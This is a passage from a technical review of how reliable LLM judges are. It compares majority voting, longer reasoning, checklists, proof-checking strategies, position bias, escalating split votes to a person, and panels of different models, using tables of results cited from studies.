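A judge can also spend extra computation on one long chain of thought instead of several short judgements. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. They used small Qwen 3 models, which have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. Voting used three times the computation of a single verdict, which implies three votes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest model tested, which has 4 billion parameters.

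| Category | One verdict, no reasoning | Vote, 3× computation | Reasoning mode | Computation for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 1.5× |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 61.7 | 78.8 | 1.9× |
| Safety | 84.2 | 84.5 | 87.7 | 1.5× |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 77.8 | 96.1 | 2.5× |

Averaged over the four categories, voting added 0.9 points, while reasoning added 10.5 and cost less. For the two smaller models, voting added 0.5 and 1.8 points, and reasoning added about 10. Voting beat reasoning only on Safety, where it was ahead by less than a point for both smaller models.

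Reasoning does better than voting because it corrects errors that the judge would otherwise repeat. On Chat Hard, 22.5% of the verdicts were right only with reasoning, and 4.0% were right only without it. Without reasoning, the judge must have gotten most of that 22.5% wrong nearly every time, because otherwise a vote would have corrected more of them.

On the safety items, written criteria helped most. Jayarao and colleagues gave the judge a checklist that described a proper refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 84.2% to 95.3% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 71.6% to 84.5%, with about 25% more computation. The smallest model did worse with the checklist, though it scored below 50% even without it. The judge had apparently been applying the wrong standard, which asking it three times would not correct.

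This is weak evidence about safety judging, because the models were very small and choosing the safer of two responses is a different task from deciding whether a single message is harmful.

### Long agent transcripts

Peng and colleagues' yes-or-no items include research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and coding-agent transcripts averaging 49,400. A judge may have to check dozens of tool calls to find out whether a coding agent followed one rule. Peng and colleagues drew nine verdicts per item at temperature 1 from six judges, on a fifth of the benchmark. The table shows how many points the score changed compared with a single verdict. The single-verdict scores come from the full benchmark, so they only approximate the starting scores on that fifth.

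| Judge, on coding transcripts | One verdict | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

On research reports, the same judges gained only 0.6 points on average with five votes, and none gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. They started higher on this task, at about 89% to 92%.

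The coding figures depend on few items. The score averages accuracy on satisfied and violated requirements within each of four categories, and only 17% of the coding items are violations. If the subset has the same share, it contains about 29 violations, or seven per category. Changing the verdict on one violation would then move the overall score by nearly two points, so the pattern across the six judges is more trustworthy than any single row.

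Prompts mattered more here too, but their effects were less predictable. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Voting is safer when there are no labels to test a prompt on, but it is expensive because five votes on an average coding transcript require reading about 250,000 tokens. Checking several requirements in one call would save money, but every judge lost accuracy on the coding transcripts when given four or five requirements per call, in some cases more than 30 points.

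### Extra checks or extra solutions?

When a mathematics problem has a short final answer, there are two ways to spend more computation. One can sample more solutions and take the most common answer, or sample fewer solutions and have a judge check each of them several times. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these at equal cost. In the second method, the judge checks every solution V times, and the solution with the highest average probability of "yes, correct" wins. If a check costs λ times as much as a solution, S solutions with V checks each cost as much as

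S(1 + λV) solutions.

If one check takes twice as much compute as writing one solution (λ = 2), writing 8 solutions and checking each 32 times takes as much compute as writing 520 solutions. Earlier comparisons ignored the compute used for checking and matched only the number of solutions, which made checking look like a clear improvement.

The table shows how much more computation the checking method needed than plain answer voting, to match it and then to beat it. The same model wrote and checked the solutions, and in the first three rows it had extra training as a checker. MATH contains school competition problems, and AIME is a harder American competition.

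| Model | Problems | To match answer voting | To beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained checker | MATH | 8× | 128× for a 3.8% gain |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained checker | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× for nearly double the accuracy |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained checker | MATH | 64× | 512× for a 5.4% gain |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | MATH | 4× | 64× for a 1.7% gain |
| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× for a 2.5% gain |

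Generating extra solutions is therefore more efficient than checking them until extra solutions stop helping, which happened at around 128 solutions for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. After that, only checking can improve the result. Checking helps most on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote but a checker can still recognise it. On the hardest MATH problems, it improved accuracy by up to 30% in relative terms.

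Even then, most of the extra computation should go to solutions. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows with computation to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution to the power 0.39. Ten times the computation would therefore call for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks on each.

These models are small or old, and some of the tests are small too. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a 2.5% gain is less than one problem. A stronger checker would change the comparison, since for Llama 3.1 8B the trained checker matched the untrained one's accuracy with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation.

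### Checking proofs

A proof has no final answer to vote on, so a judge has to check it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried majority voting on 300 graded proofs of olympiad problems and found that it made almost no difference. They also tried rejecting a proof if any check flagged an error, and the results improved steadily with more checks.

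Suppose, for example, that each check has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 3% chance of rejecting a good one. With five checks, a majority finds the flaw only 16% of the time, less often than a single check. Rejecting a proof if any check reports an error catches 83% of bad proofs, but also rejects 14% of good ones. The individual checks are informative even though most of them miss the flaw, because a reported error is ten times as likely for a bad proof as for a good one.

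The best version in these experiments checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, a single check of the proof accepted 92% of the correct proofs and caught about 68% of the flawed ones (inferred from its combined score). The best version, which makes at most seven checks, accepted 86% and caught 84%.

The true loss of valid proofs may be smaller than that, because some of the gold labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues checked 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but that were labelled correct. In ten of them, the model had found a serious error that the human graders had missed, and its objection was baseless in only four. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

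*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that voting is useless for proofs. It reports what share of flawed proofs GPT-OSS-120B catches if it may reject no more than 5% of the valid ones. On Hard2Verify, a set of competition solutions with human labels, the share rose from 54.4% with one check to 69.2% with 16. On two other sets, it rose from zero to 38.4% and 35.9%. It started at zero on those sets because a single check rejected too many valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof.

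This is probably because 16 checks allow a threshold other than a majority, like the seven-out-of-nine rule for the lenient judge in the previous section. In the example above, rejecting a proof when at least three of the 16 checks are negative would catch 90% of the flawed proofs and reject only 1% of the valid ones, while requiring a majority would catch only about 3% of the flawed ones. The percentages for Hard2Verify are rough because it has only 37 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows one wrong rejection.

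*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) also found that a judge that checks a proof several times often spots the mistake at least once. Having the judge pick the best of its own judgements improved its checking, but didn't help it choose the best proof from a set.

### The gains side by side

The table shows one or two typical results per task. Scores are accuracy or balanced accuracy in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give a rank correlation multiplied by 100 and the share of flawed proofs caught at the 5% limit.

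| Task (gold label) | Study | Judge | One verdict | Votes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary matches article (human) | *Rating Roulette* | Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 3 | +2.3 |
| Summary matches article (human) | *Rating Roulette* | Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 3 | +1.2 |
| Hard pairs (known answer) | Morandi | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.0 | 10 | +3.7 |
| Safer response (labelled pairs) | Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | 84.2 | 3 | +0.3 |
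| Better reasoning (labelled pairs) | Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | 77.1 | 3 | +0.7 |
| Research reports (human) | Peng and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 5 | +1.1 |
| Coding transcripts (human) | Peng and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | 5 | +4.3 |
| Coding transcripts (human) | Peng and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | 9 | −3.6 |
| Ranking by instructions followed (human) | Wen and colleagues | GLM-4.6 | 42.2 | 5 | +6.2 |
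| Flawed proofs caught (human) | *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* | GPT-OSS-120B | 54.4 | 16 | +14.8 |

The accuracy gains are much smaller than the jury theorem would imply. If Qwen 3 4B had had a 77.1% chance of being right on every reasoning pair, three votes would have added 9.6 points, which is about the most that three votes can add. The actual gain was 0.7 points. With ten votes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reached about 94% on JudgeBench if every pair had been equally hard for it, but it reached 77.7%. Either a model's chance of being right is close to 0 or 1 on most items, or, as in the earlier worked example, the gains on easy items and the losses on hard ones largely cancel.

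That also explains why starting accuracy predicts so little about the gain from voting. Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash are less than three points apart on coding transcripts, yet Seed gained 0.3 points from five votes and DeepSeek gained 4.3. Seed's overall score also varied least between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points against 0.52, which suggests that it mostly made the same errors each time. Prompts, checklists and longer reasoning can do more than voting because they change p, and can raise it from below one half to above it on some items.

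Voting can lower a judge's score when the judge is usually wrong on too many items, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B on coding. Peng and colleagues ran it nine times on each coding item and grouped the items by how often it was right. It was right more often than not on 80.2% of them. On the other 19.8%, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three votes 6.5%, of five votes 4.4% and of seven votes 2.4%. (With nine votes the figure is zero by definition, because the same nine runs defined the groups.) Losing all of those correct verdicts costs at most 2.1 points of ordinary accuracy, but the balanced score fell by 3.6. The losses were therefore probably mostly on violations, which are rare and so count for more in the balanced score, meaning that the judge became more likely to approve transcripts in which the agent had broken a rule as votes were added.

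## When does voting leave errors in place or make them worse?

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to be right on most individual items. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times, and compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote on each question. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. For Qwen, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama, it lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions but raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3%.

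### How most items can lose while the average gains

Both results can hold because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time, but it can raise accuracy by as much as 45 points on a question the model answers correctly 55% of the time.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on six questions out of ten, 55% of the time on two, and 100% of the time on the last two. A single answer is right 37% of the time on average. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls to zero on the first six questions and reaches 100% on the other four, for an average of 40%. In Bahuguna's data, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy by as much as 47 points on a single question and raised it by as much as 66 on another.

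The number of harmed questions therefore overstates the harm for anyone who just wants as many right answers as possible. When a model gets a question right one time in ten, a correct answer is mostly luck, and voting removes the luck. But the average gain is also less secure than it looks, because all of Qwen's gain came from 47 easier questions that Bahuguna had used to form the hypotheses. On the other 151, accuracy was 31.8% with either one answer or 64. Llama's results are harder to interpret because its single answers were barely better than guessing, which would score 25%.

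When a judge has two possible verdicts, voting lowers accuracy only on items that the judge usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right, so a good judge should lose accuracy on far fewer items. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, was usually wrong on about a fifth of Peng and colleagues' coding items. Longer reasoning also shrinks this group. Althoubi found that Qwen3-8B was right in fewer than half of its samples on 47.0% of the GPQA Diamond questions with its reasoning mode off, and on 33.9% with it on.

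### Why the gates failed

One possible remedy is a gate, a rule that uses a few samples to decide how to handle each question. Bahuguna's first gate sampled eight answers. If at least six agreed, it returned that answer; otherwise it took the majority of 64. This saved about a third of the samples but barely changed accuracy, which was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each within 0.2 points of always using 64 votes.

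The gate had little chance of beating the full vote, however well agreement predicts correctness. It returns the most common answer whether it stops at eight samples or continues to 64, so if the model's most likely answer is wrong, the gate usually returns that answer either way. To do better, a rule would have to reject the most common answer on questions where it is wrong. Bahuguna calculated that Qwen would reach 48.6% accuracy if the best number of votes were chosen for each question with the correct answers known in advance. That figure is probably about four points too high, because the calculation used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score the result.

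Agreement was also a poor guide to whether the leading answer was right. Qwen's leading answer was right on 34% of questions when it had less than half the votes, 28% when it had between half and three quarters, and 52.5% when it had more than three quarters. For Llama, the figures were 30%, 33% and 29%.

Bahuguna doesn't explain this. Althoubi suggests that reasoning makes a model's samples agree on the same wrong answer more often. But Bahuguna's models have no separate reasoning mode, so a comparison between reasoning modes can't fully explain Bahuguna's results. Agreement was also a strong sign of correctness in Althoubi's own data. On MATH-500, a right answer from Qwen3 had more agreement than a wrong one 92% to 96% of the time. Agreement may be a weaker sign of correctness when a model knows little about the subject and the wrong options are designed to look plausible.

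Bahuguna's second gate used token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Low entropy is supposed to indicate confidence. But the gate averaged entropy over the whole chain of thought, where only one of about 600 tokens was the answer, so it effectively measured how predictable the prose was. In a sample of Qwen's chains, the average entropy was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it.

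The answer token's probability couldn't show which chain of thought to trust. Even when one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave that sample's answer more than 700 million times the probability of the next best option. The chain of thought had apparently settled the answer before the model wrote it. Across different questions, right answers came with slightly more confidence than wrong ones, but Bahuguna found no clear difference between right and wrong answers to the same question.

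### Confident errors in stronger models

Voting cannot correct an error that appears in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, with the same meaning, in each of 15 further samples. Among Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. As models improve, voting may therefore be unable to correct a growing share of their remaining errors.

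Tan and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between samples could identify errors. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, an error that varied between samples showed more disagreement than a right answer 88% of the time. A self-consistent error did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This result partly follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors are ones on which the samples agree. Stronger evidence that these errors are hard to detect is that a detector trained on the model's internal activations also did worse on them, scoring 79% compared with 92% on the others.

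*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students on a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of them.

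In a smaller test of 48 questions, each sampled ten times, the majority was wrong in 36% of high-agreement cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus got only 58% of the questions right overall, and Ding notes that some answer keys look wrong. The results are therefore better evidence that confident errors recur than of how common they are in current models.

Bahuguna cites Zhang and colleagues' study of financial questions as evidence of the same problem in models that are usually right. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made 60% of their errors on questions where their answers stayed steady. But the full counts show that steadiness is still informative.

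| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Unsteady answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The odds of an error were 8.2 times as high for unsteady answers (801 to 1,577) as for steady ones (1,213 to 19,579). Most errors were in steady answers only because nearly 90% of all answers were steady.

Most of these tests reworded the question. Each combined an original question with three variants of one type, such as shuffled options, paraphrases, translations or added irrelevant text. Only one of the ten types, which repeated the question with different instructions for how to reason, came close to resampling. In that test, about 5% of all cases were steady and wrong, similar to the overall rate. Rewording can change a model's answer in more ways than resampling can, so a filter based on resampling alone would probably let through even more errors.

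Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their result barely depends on the cut-off for a steady answer, but this largely follows from their formula. For multiple-choice questions, the consistency of the four answers is

1 − H/log 4,

where H is their entropy. Four matching answers score 1, a 3–1 split scores 0.59 and a 2–2 split scores 0.5. No score between 0.59 and 1 is possible, so any cut-off in that range, including the 0.8 that they use, selects only unanimous answers. The 23,170 observations also come from just 800 questions, so they are far from independent.

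The share of errors that were steady was 48% on the easiest of the three exams but 83% on FinQA, where the models calculate answers from financial tables. Wrong answers can vary more in a calculation than in a multiple-choice question, so the models may have misread the tables in the same way each time, or some of the gold labels may be wrong.

These studies all concern answers, but current judges also make confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares GPT-6 with JEV, a judge model that returns a probability for each possible verdict. When choosing the better response, GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25% to 41% of its errors, compared with 12% to 21% for JEV.

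### Repeatable judges with a consistent bias

Norman and colleagues measured both repeatability and correctness. Their full study covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements, all at temperature zero. The table gives results for six of the judges on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively right. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the gold labels beyond what chance would produce:

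κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Judge | Repeatability | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 21.9% | 80.4% | 0.58 |
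| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 86.8% | 0.72 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equally repeatable, but their accuracy differs by 32 points. Across the 17 judges with published repeatability figures, the correlation between repeatability and kappa is about 0.3, or 0.6 without Qwen 3 8B. More repeatable judges tend to be better, but repeatability is a poor basis for trusting any particular judge.

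On MT-Bench, whose labels come from human preferences, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeatability (0.992) and the largest position bias (0.192). Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between one half and the first position's share of wins, so a bias of 0.192 would mean that one position wins 69% of the time. Leaving ties aside, at least 38% of the verdicts would then have to change when the responses swap places, but only 18.9% did. The figures would fit if the published bias were instead the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which would mean that the favoured position wins about 60% of the time.

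In the study's most prominent finding, raw agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench was 79% to 85%, while kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably reflects how poorly the judges matched the human ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called ties and kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common labels, correcting 85% agreement for chance would still give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.78.

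Position bias tends to be smaller in more accurate judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on pairs from LLMBar, a test of how well judges evaluate instruction-following. Swapping the order within each pair changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for several MiniMax models.

Judges that give scores can be just as repeatable and just as biased. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two local models, which run on the user's own computer, score each of 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same responses and agreed closely with one another.

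| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human scores | Average overrating | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points | 18.6 points |

Llama's scores were more repeatable than the other judge's but less accurate. Its three scores for each response had an average standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so averaging more of them would hardly reduce an error of 27.7 points. Subtracting the average overrating would bring the scores closer to the right level, but it wouldn't change the weak correlation. The test was narrow, though, because all the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very small and old model. If most were poor, there was little variation in quality for the judges to detect.

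Newer and larger judges can also disagree with human raters in ways that collecting more verdicts from the same judge wouldn't resolve. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, 25 verdicts from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 were enough to identify the system people preferred in 22 of 23 pairs of AI systems. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to do so on eight pairs at every sample size tested, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed on six. Because the correct answer here is defined as what people prefer, some of these disagreements may reflect different standards rather than mistakes by the judge.

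### Which errors can another sample fix?

Resampling can correct an error only if another chain of thought might avoid it. Random slips in reasoning are the clearest example of such errors. Suppose a judge checks the total on an invoice and leaves out a line in three of eleven samples. The other eight reach the right total, so the majority verdict is correct.

Resampling can't supply knowledge the model lacks. For two of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, the correct answer was B, but every student who ran them got a majority for C, even with different prompts and models. If a model were guessing, its votes would disagree, which would at least be a warning, but a model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time.

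Voting also leaves position bias in place if the responses appear in the same order every time. For Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, repeating the same prompt would have changed almost nothing, but a single call with the order reversed would have revealed the bias on more than a third of the pairs.

A judge can also misunderstand the rubric, the written criteria for its verdict, as in the earlier example of the assistant that protected a key but revealed its hidden rule. The judge will probably repeat such a mistake in most samples, so it needs a clearer prompt or an example.

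General leniency is another systematic error. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the three best judges made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. When a judge accepts a wrong answer in most samples, majority voting discards its occasional correct rejections.

### Sending split votes to a person

One practical response is to accept unanimous answers and have a person check the rest. Zhang and colleagues' counts show how well this would work on the financial questions. The table shows these counts per 1,000 answers, with steady answers treated as unanimous.

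| | Answers | Errors | Answers per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, checked by a person | 103 | 35 | 3 |
| Unanimous, accepted | 897 | 52 | 17 |
| Total | 1,000 | 87 | 12 |

If the person corrects every error among the split answers, the overall error rate falls from 8.7% to 5.2%. This means checking a tenth of the answers removes 35 of the 87 errors, while a random selection of the same size would contain only about nine. The other 52 errors remain, all among answers that nobody checks.

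Taking more samples would expose some of these errors, but not those a model makes almost every time. Many of the remaining errors may be of this kind, since most of the steady errors in the financial data were identical across every variant.

The share of errors the method misses also depends on the task. It would send 52% of the errors on the easiest exam to a person, but only 17% of those on FinQA. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using a small labelled sample to estimate how many errors remain before relying on such a filter. For example, the reviewer could check 100 randomly chosen accepted answers. If six were wrong, the error rate among all the accepted answers would probably lie between 2% and 13%.

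*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) extends this approach to a two-stage design in which a model rates every item and people rate a planned subset. It includes a method for calculating how many human ratings are needed. The design gives a better estimate of overall quality, but it doesn't correct the model's verdicts on items that people don't rate.

When a judge nearly always repeats its verdict, resampling flags few cases for people to check. Claude Opus 4.8 gave split verdicts on only about 9% of the cases in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and comparing its verdicts may be more useful than repeating the same prompt, at least for judges with strong position bias. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench, this would flag only 2.0% of the pairs, while the judge was wrong on 3.6%, so it would miss many errors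 even if every flagged pair contained one.

A judge's stated probabilities can serve as the filter instead. On 3,744 items where JEV's confidence, averaged over both orders for pairs, was at least 0.9, JEV and GPT-6 were each right about 94% to 95% of the time. Sending those items to GPT-6 would have improved accuracy very little, so *JEV-as-a-Judge* proposes accepting JEV's judgements on them and sending only the rest to GPT-6. The threshold has to be set using labelled examples of the same task. JEV's confidence was also less informative on pairs where the worse response had the more appealing style.

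*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) introduces a risk score for a panel's decisions that doesn't rely only on how much the judges agree. The score combines uncertainty about which response is better, signs that individual judges are behaving unexpectedly, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. On five benchmarks, it improved the ranking of decisions by their risk of error and identified some errors that the judges strongly agreed on.

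Passing difficult items to another judge helps only if that judge handles them better. Ding simulated a system that sent questions with low agreement to a larger GPT-4.1 model. Its best accuracy was 36%, below the 40% from using GPT-4.1-mini on every question, because the largest model was no more accurate on this test. Passing items to human reviewers can fail for the same reason. Split votes may cluster on close or highly technical items, where a hurried reviewer may also choose the more plausible response over the correct one.

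## Is a panel of different models better than one model sampled many times?

When a judge makes the same error almost every time, sampling it again rarely corrects the error, but adding a different model might. Suppose three judges each get 20% of items wrong and always repeat their own errors. Sampling any one of them again leaves its accuracy at 80%. If the three err independently, at least two are right on 89.6% of items, so a majority vote removes about half of the errors. If all three make the same errors, the panel's accuracy stays at 80%.

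*Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed panels of different models in April 2024, when most evaluations relied on one large model such as GPT-4. Its panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets and cost less than a seventh as much.

A mixed panel can also dilute favouritism. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four open model families. Judges favoured their own family's responses by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Changing the panel from an equal mix of families to an unequal one altered 18.5% of the outcomes. But the same judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the responses swapped places, and mixing families doesn't remove a position bias that all of them share.

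### How many votes is a panel worth?

The benefit of a panel depends on how often its members make mistakes on the same items. One measure of this is the correlation between two judges' errors, with each item scored 1 if the judge gets it wrong and 0 if the judge gets it right. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% of items when the correlation is 0, on about 17% when it is 0.39, and on 30% when it is 1.

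The effective number of votes is how many independent votes would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation).

This rearranges the earlier formula for the variance of an average. Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five such judges count as 1.95, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/0.391 = 2.56.

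Sampling one judge repeatedly can help less than using a panel of different models, because the samples tend to share the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between samples from the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Unlimited samples would therefore be worth at most 1.06 independent votes from a Qwen3 judge and 1.5 from a MiniMax judge. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one sample, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

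### Nine judges against the best of them

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On items from two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. On items from a third, AlphaNLI, each judge chose between two hypotheses. The gold label was the most common answer among 100 human annotators. A further test used preference pairs from RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 items from each set.

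| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Error rates estimated without labels | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent votes | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

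The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000, fewer than the number of tied votes. Weighting the votes hardly helped, even when the weights came from gold labels. Weights based on error correlations gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* concludes that correlated errors cause most of the 22-point gap between the MNLI panel and the simulation, and that shared item difficulty explains only 6.8% of it. But the study measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, which can miss items that are easy for people but hard for every model. It also sorted difficulty into three bands, and with ten bands the explained share rose to 13.5%.

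A simple statistical model supports this reading. It assumes that each item is equally difficult for all nine judges and that the judges err independently given that difficulty. If difficulty varies across items according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) that matches the panel's average accuracy and error correlation, the model predicts that all nine judges will be right on 28.8% of the MNLI items and all wrong on 4.7%. The actual figures were 29.0% and 5.1%. It also predicts a majority accuracy of 70.9%, close to the actual 72.0%. The panel's results therefore look much like those of a single judge sampled nine times, in that voting can't correct the errors on items that most of the judges get wrong.

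Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families. The correlation was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.16 between Gemini and Llama 4 Scout. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes, slightly less than the 2.09 for an average group of seven, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

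### Was the comparison fair to the panel?

The study picked the best single judge in hindsight, using the gold labels. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. Without labels, someone might have chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best of the nine judges on SNLI at 84.2% but scored 68.3% on MNLI.

Identifying the best judge in advance takes many labels. With error rates and correlations like those on MNLI, the measured difference between two judges has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on 100 items and 1.6 points on 1,000. The top two judges on MNLI scored 71.8% and 70.1%, and even the full test set was barely large enough to separate them. A judge that is far ahead is easier to identify, but a panel is a reasonable safeguard for anyone who can't tell which judge is best.

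The gold labels are also uncertain on some items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but 36 of those were in the third of items on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22 no label was chosen by as many as half of the annotators. Human votes lose value in the same way. Ten labels drawn at random from each item's annotators were worth only 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, although the draws within each item were independent.

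Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole shortfall, however. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a poll, they were worth 1.99.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the test to 32 judges on the same three collections. When each verdict was counted as right or wrong, the panels were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes. Li and colleagues then compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. By this measure, the panels came as close to the human shares as 2.3 randomly chosen annotators would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. So a panel gives more information about how people divide on an item than the count of right and wrong verdicts implies, but 32 models still give less than four people would.

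Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges don't make the best panel. Replacing at most two members of a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the members' errors more varied. The replaced models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

### Four models against 32 samples of one

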